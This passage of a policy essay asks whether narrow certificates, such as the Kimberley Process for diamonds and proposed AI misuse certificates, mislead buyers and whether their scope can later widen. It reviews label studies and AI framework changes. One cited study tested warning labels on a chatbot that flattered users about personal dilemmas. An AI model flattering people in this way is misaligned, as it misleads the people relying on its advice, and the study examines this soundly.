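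The organic halo was also stronger among students who cared more about the environment. If the same is true of jewellery, the shoppers who ask for a conflict-free diamond may be the ones most likely to overrate it. But someone buying a ring has more reason to check than a student rating a cookie, and these experiments cannot show how much that matters.

### Security labels on smart devices

Several governments now award security labels to internet-connected devices such as smart speakers. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* found that people were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. It concluded from participants' comments that the labels did not create a false sense of security. This is some evidence against the critics, but people who overrate a label are unlikely to know it, so their comments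 may not reveal it.

Chiang, Emami-Naeini and Cobb, in *IoT labels' impact on security and privacy concerns*, showed 179 Americans a smart speaker in its box, with or without a security label. The label eased worries about both security and privacy. The researchers had told all participants that the scheme was meant to make both more transparent, so participants had good reason to expect the label to cover privacy and may not have been reading more into it than they were told.

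The survey also showed no clear difference between a scheme that accepted the maker's word that a device met the standard and one that required an outside audit. With about 26 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference. If the result held in a larger sample, it would be worrying, because companies would have little commercial reason to pay for an audit.

### Seals on AI systems

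de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with a seal for "trustworthy AI". In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional program called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw the seal, with a note explaining what it meant.

| Experiment | Participants | Seal | Rise in trust in its competence | Rise in trust in its goodwill and integrity |
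|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 |
| Second | 232 | Lists seven principles | 2.63 | 1.97 |
| Third | 846 | Lists seven principles | about 0.8 | about 0.9 |

All the rises are in points on seven-point scales. The third experiment is the most reliable because it used a representative British sample, while the first two used volunteers recruited mainly through social media and direct messages. The third also covered university admissions and recommendations for music and television, and the seal had about the same effect at high and low stakes. The comparison group read that its system "has not received a certification label", which may have lowered that group's trust and made the seal's effect look larger.

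The trust questions included whether MyJob "cares about my well-being", which no panel could certify, though experts can check whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly. But the seal was broad, so much of the extra trust may have been reasonable.

People who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less. That could be unfair if the certificate were narrow. A company that had worked hard to remove age discrimination from its hiring software might lose customers to a rival whose only advantage was a certificate against biological misuse.

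Other researchers have found weaker effects. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier work, including a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports that a label could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but that concerns about the system's performance were harder to address. People therefore do not seem to assume that a seal settles every concern.

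*Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) comes closest to testing a narrow AI seal. Pfeuffer showed 102 people ratings for the data security and privacy of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Their general trust in the products rose with the rating, and their anxiety fell. They trusted unlabeled products about as much as those with a middling rating, so they were already assuming a fair amount of protection. Since privacy is a legitimate reason to trust a voice assistant, the experiment does not show how much of the trust was unjustified.

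*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) later used the same traffic-light design to rate overall trustworthiness. Among 100 people, a better rating again increased trust, and it also made them more willing to use and pay for the product. It did not improve their opinion of the brand, which limits the halo effect, but the brands, like the fridges, were fictional, so participants had no history with them.

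Unlike Schuldt's chocolate study, none of these experiments showed people a seal for one harm and then asked about an unrelated one. The food studies make it likely that some trust would spread from a biological misuse certificate to other qualities, such as the accuracy of a chatbot's medical advice, but how much is unknown.

### What do diamond buyers think "conflict-free" means?

No one appears to have published a survey of what diamond buyers think a Kimberley certificate covers. This is a serious gap in the case against the Kimberley Process, because critics have claimed for years that it misleads consumers. They have good evidence that sellers cite Kimberley compliance as proof of responsible sourcing and that stones from embargoed areas reach the legal trade, but neither shows what buyers believe.

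Surveys about website seals show that people often read more into a seal than it certifies. Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) reports a 2000 study by the accountants who ran the WebTrust seal for online shops. In that study, 22% of consumers wrongly believed that the seal protected them absolutely against fraud, and 59% that the accountant had approved the shop's business practices. Europakonsument's *Online trust marks under evaluation* describes a later survey of 573 consumers in 19 European countries, who trusted such marks but knew very little about their criteria.

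Researchers could cheaply survey a few hundred recent diamond buyers, asking whether a conflict-free stone might have come from a mine where soldiers forced people to dig. Under the Kimberley definition, the answer is yes. Many buyers would probably get it wrong, but that is a guess.

### Is narrowness the cause?

Broad certificates can also give false credibility, so narrow scope may not be its main cause. The Responsible Jewellery Council's standards cover human rights, working conditions and the environment. Yet in 2018 Human Rights Watch found that many jewellers relied too heavily on the council in their human rights checks and used its certification to present their gold and diamonds as "responsible".

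The weakness here was in how compliance was checked. Human Rights Watch reported that by 2020 the council still did not require members to trace their materials fully or to make robust human rights assessments on the ground. Auditors of jewellery supply chains often worked remotely, and some lacked human rights expertise. The breadth of the standard hardly mattered for the roughly 30% of members who had not completed certification, because they had not yet shown that they met it.

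A narrow certificate can fail in the same way. The American Energy Star label covers only energy efficiency. Chiang and colleagues recount that in 2010 government investigators obtained it for several fake products, including a "gas-powered alarm clock".

So buyers can be wrong about which harms a certifier tested for, or how well it tested. To compare the two errors, suppose a second certifier tests the 1,000 items from earlier for both harms but catches each only half the time.

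| Certifier | Items that pass | Have harm A | Have harm B | Have neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% | 20% | 76% |
| Catches 90% of harm A, ignores harm B | 955 | 0.5% | 20% | 80% |
| Catches half of each | about 878 | 2.6% | 11% | 87% |

A buyer who completely trusts the broad but sloppy certifier is wrong about one in seven of the items it passes, compared with one in five for the narrow certifier. But items with harm A are about five times as common among those the broad certifier passes. If harm A is help with a biological weapon and harm B is unfair treatment of job applicants, most people would rather have the narrow certifier.

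Narrow scope is therefore one cause of false credibility, but widening a certificate would help only if the certifier could test the added harms reasonably well. To isolate the effect of scope, researchers could show two groups the same seal, one with a narrow explanation and the other with a broad one, and ask both about a harm that only the broad explanation covers. If both groups gave the same answers, people would be ignoring the scope.

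### Rules against overclaiming

American and European regulators have written rules about partial claims, mainly for environmental marketing. The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, revised in 2012, address seals that do not state their basis. The Commission reasons that shoppers will probably take such a seal to mean that the product is good for the environment in general, which sellers can hardly ever prove. The Commission therefore says sellers should not use the seal without clear and prominent wording that limits it to specific benefits.

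One of the Commission's examples, which is also relevant to the jewellery council, involves a vague claim backed by broad testing. An independent expert body examines 35 environmental attributes of a window cleaner and awards it a seal reading "Environment Approved". The Commission still considers the seal likely to deceive, because shoppers may think the product does no harm at all.

The Guides explain how the Commission applies the general American ban on deceptive practices. They are not binding in themselves, so the Commission would still have to prove deception in each case.

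Under EU Directive 2024/825, whose rules have applied since 27 September 2026, a trader may not make an environmental claim about a whole product when the claim concerns only one aspect of it. For instance, a seller cannot advertise a product as "made with recycled material" if only the packaging is recycled. The directive also bans sustainability labels unless they come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. This rule covers social as well as environmental characteristics, so it can apply to a private "responsibly sourced" label on a diamond.

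The ban on whole-product claims would fit the diamond trade well, but it covers only environmental claims. If a jeweller called its stones responsible because they complied with the Kimberley Process, a regulator who objected would have to use the general ban on misleading consumers, which the directive extended to social characteristics.

Another new rule bars traders from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a special feature of their own. Every rough diamond entering the EU needs a Kimberley certificate, so the rule seems to forbid advertising the certificate as a special feature. A jeweller could argue that polished stones are a different category and need no certificate.

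An AI misuse certificate would mostly fall outside these new rules, since resistance to biological misuse is not an environmental claim and probably not a social characteristic in the directive's sense. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* notes that European law already forbids traders to display a trust mark without authorisation, but an authorised developer could still exaggerate what its certificate means. Consumer law also does little for hospitals and school authorities, because they buy as organisations. The certifier would have to protect such buyers itself, by licensing its mark only to developers who print the full wording next to it.

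### Two ways to word an AI certificate

A developer whose model had passed a test for biological misuse might like this wording:

> Certified Safe AI. This model has passed independent misuse testing.

The second sentence is true, but the certificate is misleading. "Safe" suggests that somebody checked for every kind of harm, and "misuse testing" suggests every kind of misuse. A buyer also cannot tell which version passed or when.

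A more honest certificate would be longer:

> The certifier tested this model for only one risk, help with biological weapons. The certifier is 95% confident that version 4.1, with its filters on, less than doubles the success of people with an undergraduate science degree at harmless tasks that stand in for making a known biological weapon, compared with using the internet alone. The certifier did not test help for trained biologists, hacking, fraud, medical advice, discrimination, or harmful actions that the model takes by itself. This certificate does not cover products built on the model. It expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters.

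The line about other products matters because few hospitals would use the bare model. Most would buy a chatbot that another company had built by adding its own instructions and data to the model. *AI Certification* (2021) warns that uniform certificates may be problematic when an AI system is a small, inseparable part of something larger.

No researcher appears to have tested a certificate like this one. Related experiments support some of its choices, including the decision to avoid words such as "safe" and "trustworthy". Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent than those who read "reliable", though the wording did not significantly change their judgements of particular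 situations.

There is also good reason to print the limits on the certificate itself. Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini (2024), in *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, showed 518 people labels for three imaginary smart thermostats. Most people answered questions about security and privacy correctly when the label included those details, but when it had only a logo and a code to scan with a phone, few scanned the code. A short explanation of the code's purpose improved people's understanding, but still few of them used it. This counts against the Federal Trade Commission's suggested fix for its window cleaner, a line sending shoppers to a website for the details.

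But people can read a fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. Schuldt and Schwarz's students saw the correct calorie count and still misjudged the organic cookies. A list of untested harms might work better because it directly contradicts the mistaken inference, whereas a student who knows that two cookies contain 160 calories may not know how many calories other brands contain. Listing what the certifier did test may even make the problem worse. De Almeida and colleagues found that naming seven principles on the seal made people trust the system more, and their seal did not mention any limits.

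Even a direct warning may not change what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them, and some saw a label warning of this. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations) and in its performance (by 0.11), but did little to make them less susceptible to its advice. A label that disclosed only that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect.

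So the longer wording would probably help people answer questions about what the certificate covers, but there is little reason to expect it to change many purchases. Professional buyers may do better than the students and online volunteers in these experiments, since checking documents is part of their job, but this is also untested.

Before issuing a certificate, a certifier could test whether people read too much into it. It could show each draft to hospital purchasing staff and ordinary users, ask them whether anyone had tested the model's medical advice, and then have them choose between a certified chatbot and an uncertified one with better medical results. With 400 people for each wording, the margin of error on the share who got the question wrong would be about five percentage points.

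## Can a narrow certificate be widened later?

A certifier can use careful wording to tell buyers what a certificate leaves out, but only a wider scope would cover the missing harms. A defender of a narrow start could therefore accept most objections to it and reply that the certifier can widen the scheme once it works. The Kimberley Process is a test of that reply, because its members have debated a wider definition of conflict diamonds since 2012 and still use the old one.

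### 2012: "other situations of violence"

In 2011 the participants set up a committee to review the scheme, including its core definitions. The United States took the chair the next year and proposed new wording, which Rapaport's *Changing the Definition of Conflict Diamonds* quotes. Under that wording, conflict diamonds would include stones that finance armed conflict "or other situations of violence", or that are "otherwise directly related to" such conflict or violence.

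Gillian Milovanovic, the American chair of the Kimberley Process, explained the proposed wider definition in its *“Frequently Asked Questions” Concerning a Revised Definition of “Conflict Diamond”*. The definition could cover wars between states and grave violence over a long period, but not isolated cases or violence unrelated to diamonds. The scheme could also refuse certificates to a single mine without blocking the rest of the country's exports. This would have softened the all-or-nothing penalty that makes a wider scheme risky for poor miners.

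Asian and African governments resisted. Golan's *Gillian Milovanovic* reports that they feared losing trade over events such as border clashes between India and Pakistan, a territorial dispute between China and Japan, or fire across the border between Gaza and Israel. Milovanovic answered that the plenary, the scheme's annual meeting of all participants, would decide each case. A country's friends could still have vetoed any action against it there, which made her answer reassuring but also weakened the proposal.

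In November 2012 a committee declined to endorse the change. IDEX Online's *KP Chair* (2012) reports that Milovanovic called the proposal "a starting point, not a take-it-or-leave-it proposition". The plenary that month passed the question to the next chair, South Africa.

She made her best argument ten years before Russia invaded Ukraine. She wrote that a body that works by consensus should agree on its rules before a crisis, because afterwards it could only improvise, which would raise doubts about fairness.

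### 2018: Canada adds labour

The next serious text came from Canada, with support from the World Diamond Council and the civil society coalition. IPIS's *Kimberley Process must progress reform talks on diamond violence or risk irrelevance* quotes parts of it. The actors it covered included "public security forces or private (including criminal or mercenary) armed groups", and the harms included forced labour, the worst forms of child labour, breaches of the laws of war, and "systemic and widespread" violence. This was close to what Human Rights Watch had been asking for.

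At the Brussels plenary that November, delegates spent hours debating whether the scheme should discuss these subjects at all. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained that some governments, which it did not name, had consistently blocked any discussion of the substance. The plenary agreed only that proposals had been put forward.

The three-year reform cycle ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without a new definition of conflict diamonds. Stephane Fischler, then president of the World Diamond Council, had thought one was very close, according to IDEX Online. In its *KP CSC Closing Speech* (2019), the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition told delegates that the scheme had chosen to protect "state interests against rebels seeking to overthrow them". It credited the cycle with only modest improvements to the way governments review one another.

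### 2025: the reformers use the veto

In May 2025 the African producers, who had long resisted a wider definition, proposed one. Diamond World's *Kimberley Process edges closer to expanding definition of conflict diamonds* reported that the exact wording was not yet public. Rapaport later paraphrased it as covering armed and non-state groups, people and organisations under UN Security Council sanctions, and the allies of any of these. It would have applied when these parties financed armed conflict or threatened legitimate governments or the welfare of mining communities.

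By the Dubai plenary that November, negotiators had added armed conflict and "systematic or widespread violence". The civil society coalition had pushed for that last phrase for more than eight years. The list of actors now included militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies, but it stopped at "other non-state actors". (Parker's account of the World Diamond Council's demands that week also mentions state security forces. They were not in the text that divided the meeting.)

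Six participants refused it: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. They wanted the definition to cover violence by states. Canada had proposed the broader text of 2018. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025) observes that reform-minded governments like those in the EU would probably have supported the change "a few years back".

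Both sides argued from principle. The producers said that a clause on state actors could violate their sovereignty. Feriel Zerouki, the World Diamond Council's president, added that treaties never use the term and that the scheme should keep to the UN's phrase, "non-state armed groups". Jaff Bamenjo, who led the civil society coalition, thought that leaving out government abuses would lower the scheme's standards, and he did not want to be "selective" about whose violence was permitted.

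Most of the public blame fell on the six. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair*, Bin Sulayem (2025) asked why anyone would "deny Africa this victory". The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) disputes that account and reports that "vetoes came from all sides". A text that included state forces would also have failed, because many of the governments that praised the African proposal would have blocked it.

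It is hard to say whether the six were right to refuse the Dubai text. The text would have brought mercenaries and private mine guards into the definition for the first time, and the six got nothing in return for turning it down. But under a consensus rule, a partial reform can be the last one. Once the producers had a definition they could defend to customers, they would have had little reason to come back and negotiate about their own armies. Meanwhile, the delay harms the miners at risk from private guards.

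### What each wording would have covered

On a plain reading, the proposals differ a good deal in which cases they reach.

| Wording | Soldiers' violence at Marange | Attacks by private mine guards | Child labour without violence | Russia's war in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present definition | No | No | No | No |
| United States, 2012 | Yes | If systematic | No | Probably |
| Canada, 2018 | Yes | If widespread | The worst forms | Unclear |
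| Dubai text, 2025 | No | If systematic or widespread | Apparently not | No |
| EU position, 2025 | Yes | If systematic or widespread | Apparently not | Yes |

Labour was apparently no longer included by 2025, although forced labour and child labour are among the most common complaints about the scheme. The Dubai text might not have clearly covered even the recent attacks at Marange. Most of the accused guards work for a state-owned company, so Zimbabwe could have argued that they were not non-state actors.

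### Two disputes about states

Governments disagree about two kinds of state conduct, which the phrase "state actors" doesn't distinguish. One is violence against people who live or work near diamonds, as when Zimbabwe's army shot miners. The other is using diamond money to pay for a war somewhere else. Revenue from a Russian mine can buy artillery shells even if no one is abused at the mine.

The dispute over violence had already helped defeat the proposals of 2012 and 2018, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cannot be the original cause of the deadlock. But the dispute over Russian diamonds changed which compromises were possible. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS, told JCK that the EU would never agree to a new definition while the scheme was certifying Russia's stones as conflict-free. He thought everyone knew from the start that the attempt would fail.

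After the Dubai meeting, the EU's spokesperson said the definition should cover armed conflict and systematic or widespread violence by states. Separately, the EU complained about the agenda, regretting that the scheme "was prevented from discussing" Russia's diamonds, about a third of world production. In 2024 the EU had said that Russia's continued objection kept the subject out of the scheme, and that the EU and the G7 countries had therefore banned Russian diamonds themselves.

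The two disputes could be settled separately. A clause limited to violence in mining areas would cover Marange, and Russia's war in Ukraine would be left to sanctions, which the G7 countries can impose without anyone else's consent. But Ukraine would have to accept a new definition that still allowed Russian diamonds to be certified, and African governments would have to accept scrutiny of their soldiers while Russia's war was exempt. Bamenjo pointed out that Ukraine's objection is also about sovereignty, since one member of the scheme has attacked another.

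### New Delhi, and sixty vetoes

Ronnie VanderLinden, who had succeeded Zerouki, opened the New Delhi plenary on 30 November 2026 by asking for "a decision on two words". He wanted it that week, without another three-year review. On 4 December he confirmed that the definition was still unresolved. IDEX Online reports no new wording and notes that he did not say who had prevented agreement. The industry will ask Ghana, the chair for 2027, to take up the question.

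At the same meeting, Ukraine tried to put the financing of armed conflict with diamond revenue on the agenda as part of the dispute over Russian diamonds, but other participants blocked it, according to EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026). For the fourth year running, the participants could not agree on a final communiqué.

Under the consensus rule, a proposal that nearly everyone likes can easily fail. Suppose each of the 60 participants is 99% likely to accept a text, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If each is 95% likely to accept, the chance falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The real odds are better than this because governments tend to decide together in blocs.

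The Dubai text might not have passed under majority voting either. Bin Sulayem counted 30 participants in favour and four against at the ministers' meeting (the African producers named six objectors). Thirty is a large majority of those who took a side but only about half of the scheme's participants, so the text would have failed under a rule that required two-thirds of the whole membership. Any switch to majority voting would also have to be agreed by consensus.

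The scheme would also still face harder decisions after adopting a new definition. In Dubai, the civil society coalition asked how it could ever rule that particular stones were conflict diamonds, since someone would veto the ruling. The coalition added that embargoes imposed without other support had fuelled smuggling and violence in the Central African Republic.

### A fisheries label that did widen

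The Marine Stewardship Council, a nonprofit founded in 1997 by the conservation group WWF and the food company Unilever, runs a label for sustainable seafood. Its fisheries standard covered the health of fish stocks, the effect on the sea and the quality of management, but not the treatment of crews, so a boat could meet it while holding its crew captive.

That changed in stages. In 2014, as newspapers reported slavery on boats supplying Thailand's seafood industry, the council's board barred companies successfully prosecuted for forced labour in the previous two years. Under requirements added in 2019, companies that process, pack or trade certified fish need an independent labour audit unless they can show that they operate where the risk is low. Fisheries have to publish an account of what they do to prevent forced and child labour.

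The requirements are weakest at sea, where crews have the least chance of escape, because the council relies mainly on fisheries' own reports there. Labour campaigners have criticised it for this. The council also tells buyers that its label gives no assurance about working conditions, so it has expanded what it requires of companies much more than what it promises buyers. That is a sensible way to add a harm that the certifier cannot yet test well, though shoppers may think the label assures more than it does.

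The change was possible because a board of trustees sets the rules after consulting fisheries, retailers and campaigners, none of whom has a veto. Certificates also expire, after five years for a fishery and three for a trader, and auditors visit in between. A company that dislikes a new rule can leave, but it loses the label that many supermarkets ask for. A member that leaves the Kimberley Process also loses trade, since members may trade only with one another. But a Kimberley member can block a new rule before it has to choose between obeying and leaving.

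The council could also accept labour audits that other organisations already ran for factories, instead of inventing its own. An AI certifier that wanted to extend its certificate to cover discrimination in hiring would have fewer existing audits to rely on.

But the council never asked a government to accept a judgement on its own army. Its example gives reason to hope that a diamond scheme could add forced labour by companies, but much less reason to hope that it could add violence by states.

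### Optional standards above the minimum

If the members cannot agree on a higher minimum, some of them could adopt a higher standard without binding the rest. In *Polishing Up the Diamond Trade*, Murdock calls her version of this "KPCS Plus", after the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme. The present certificate would remain a yes-or-no condition for trading, and the scheme would also publish a list of recommended measures. A company that applied one of these measures across its whole supply chain could advertise it. For example, a company that marked its stones so that buyers could trace them could use the label "Kimberley Process Plus: Laser Etched".

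Murdock expects a voluntary label to let companies compete for customers who care about ethics, and to help the scheme's members learn which measures work before making them compulsory. Governments could also try out a rule that a few vetoes had blocked. She wants governments and campaign groups to check compliance, because otherwise companies would use the label without meeting its requirements.

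The proposal would still be partly subject to the veto, because the members would have to approve the official list. The trial would also tend to miss the worst mines, since one whose guards set dogs on trespassers is unlikely to volunteer. It might therefore show that a rule works well at careful companies without showing what it would do elsewhere. The word "Plus" is also vague, so a buyer could easily take a laser mark, which helps to show where a stone came from, as proof that the miners there were well treated.

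Asscher (2022) told a UN meeting that the industry wanted to avoid "a two-tier diamond industry". Small diggers would probably end up in the lower tier, because they cannot afford tracing equipment or audits.

The scheme already has a weak version of the optional layer. In 2021 the plenary accepted seven principles of responsible sourcing as best practice, including human rights, labour rights and protection of the environment. These were easier to agree on than a definition, partly because they were not binding. In 2025 the civil society coalition said that recognising the principles had "not led to any change in how the KP works". The coalition thanked a working group for developing a guide to applying them, but complained that some participants were trying to limit the coalition's part in that work.

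### OpenAI drops persuasion, and Europe asks for it

AI developers have changed the scope of their commitments much faster than the diamond scheme has, sometimes by narrowing it. In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three.

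OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. To be tracked, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

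Critics doubted that this was enough. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded a nonprofit to detect deepfakes, told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who researches technology policy, argued in the same article that persuasion can be especially dangerous for children and people under authoritarian governments.

OpenAI's criteria are reasonable for identifying catastrophic risks, and persuasion fits them badly because its damage tends to build up slowly. But a danger that leaves the framework is no longer covered by OpenAI's promise to have safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's rules on political campaigning restrict users and contain no such promise about the model.

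In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its own framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm. By then, the EU's code of practice had also listed manipulation among the four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess. OpenAI signed the code, so a few months after its April change it had an outside obligation to assess part of what it had dropped.

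Developers sometimes also widen their testing outside the frameworks. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Both are ordinary harms that a misuse certificate would omit. But OpenAI chose to add these tests and could remove them as easily as it removed persuasion from its framework.

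### How discrimination became optional in the EU code

The EU code became narrower as experts drafted it. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that developers could choose whether to consider. The drafters were working from the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and employers' software could discriminate long before those models existed.

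Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that it was never meant to make assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and campaign groups made similar complaints. The final code of July 2025 partly reversed the change. Discrimination is still not one of the four compulsory risks, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when listing other possible systemic risks.

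So critics influenced the scope within a few months, even though no one had a veto. It helped that the text was still a draft and the experts had to publish successive versions for comment.

### Britain changes one word

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the change the logical next step and a way to protect the public from people who would use AI against them. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

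The government also announced a team that would work with the interior ministry to study the criminal use of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's remit therefore covered more kinds of misuse but fewer other harms.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was deeply concerned that bias had been so explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's remit, and warned that a range of harms would go unaddressed. The government could reply that equality regulators already deal with discrimination. But those regulators lack the AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models, so they are better placed to deal with past hiring decisions than to find a fault before release.

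A minister could make this change by announcement because the institute is part of a government department and no law defines its remit. A later minister could reverse it the same way.

### Rules that let scope grow

| Body | Who decides the scope | Can one participant block a change? | Is review compulsory? | Does approval expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | Member governments | Yes | Reviews recur, but need not change anything | Each parcel's certificate does; a country's membership does not |
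| Marine Stewardship Council | Board of trustees | No | Yes, at least every five years for the fisheries standard | Yes, after three or five years |
| EU code of practice | Expert drafters, with approval by EU bodies | No | The AI Act calls for review "as appropriate" | No |
| OpenAI's framework | The company | No outsider can | Only by its own promise | It issues no certificate |
| AI Security Institute | Ministers | No | No | It issues no certificate |

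Compulsory review seems to matter less than its supporters might hope, because a review produces change only if somebody can act on it despite an objection. The Kimberley Process has held long reform cycles, and the next is due to start in 2028, as Zerouki told JCK.

Rules that make it easy to add harms can also make it easy to remove them. The consensus rule for conflict diamonds stopped governments from adding state violence, but it has also stopped anyone from removing rebel finance. OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and dropped persuasion without needing anyone else's consent. A certifier that wants its scope to grow should therefore make additions easier than removals, perhaps by letting a simple majority of an independent board add a harm but requiring three-quarters to remove one.

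An AI certificate has to lapse when the model or its filters change, which would make it easier to widen. A certifier can add a requirement for the next version without taking anything away from a developer that has already passed. Diamond-producing countries don't come up for renewal in this way.

The default also matters. Under the Kimberley rules, if governments fail to agree, the old definition stays. The founders of an AI scheme could instead write into its first rules that the certificate will also cover a second named harm from a fixed date, unless the board votes to postpone the change and publishes its reasons. Developers would be more likely to accept this at the beginning, when none of them knows whose model would fail the second test. The founders would still need a workable test by that date, or the certificate would cover the second harm in name only.
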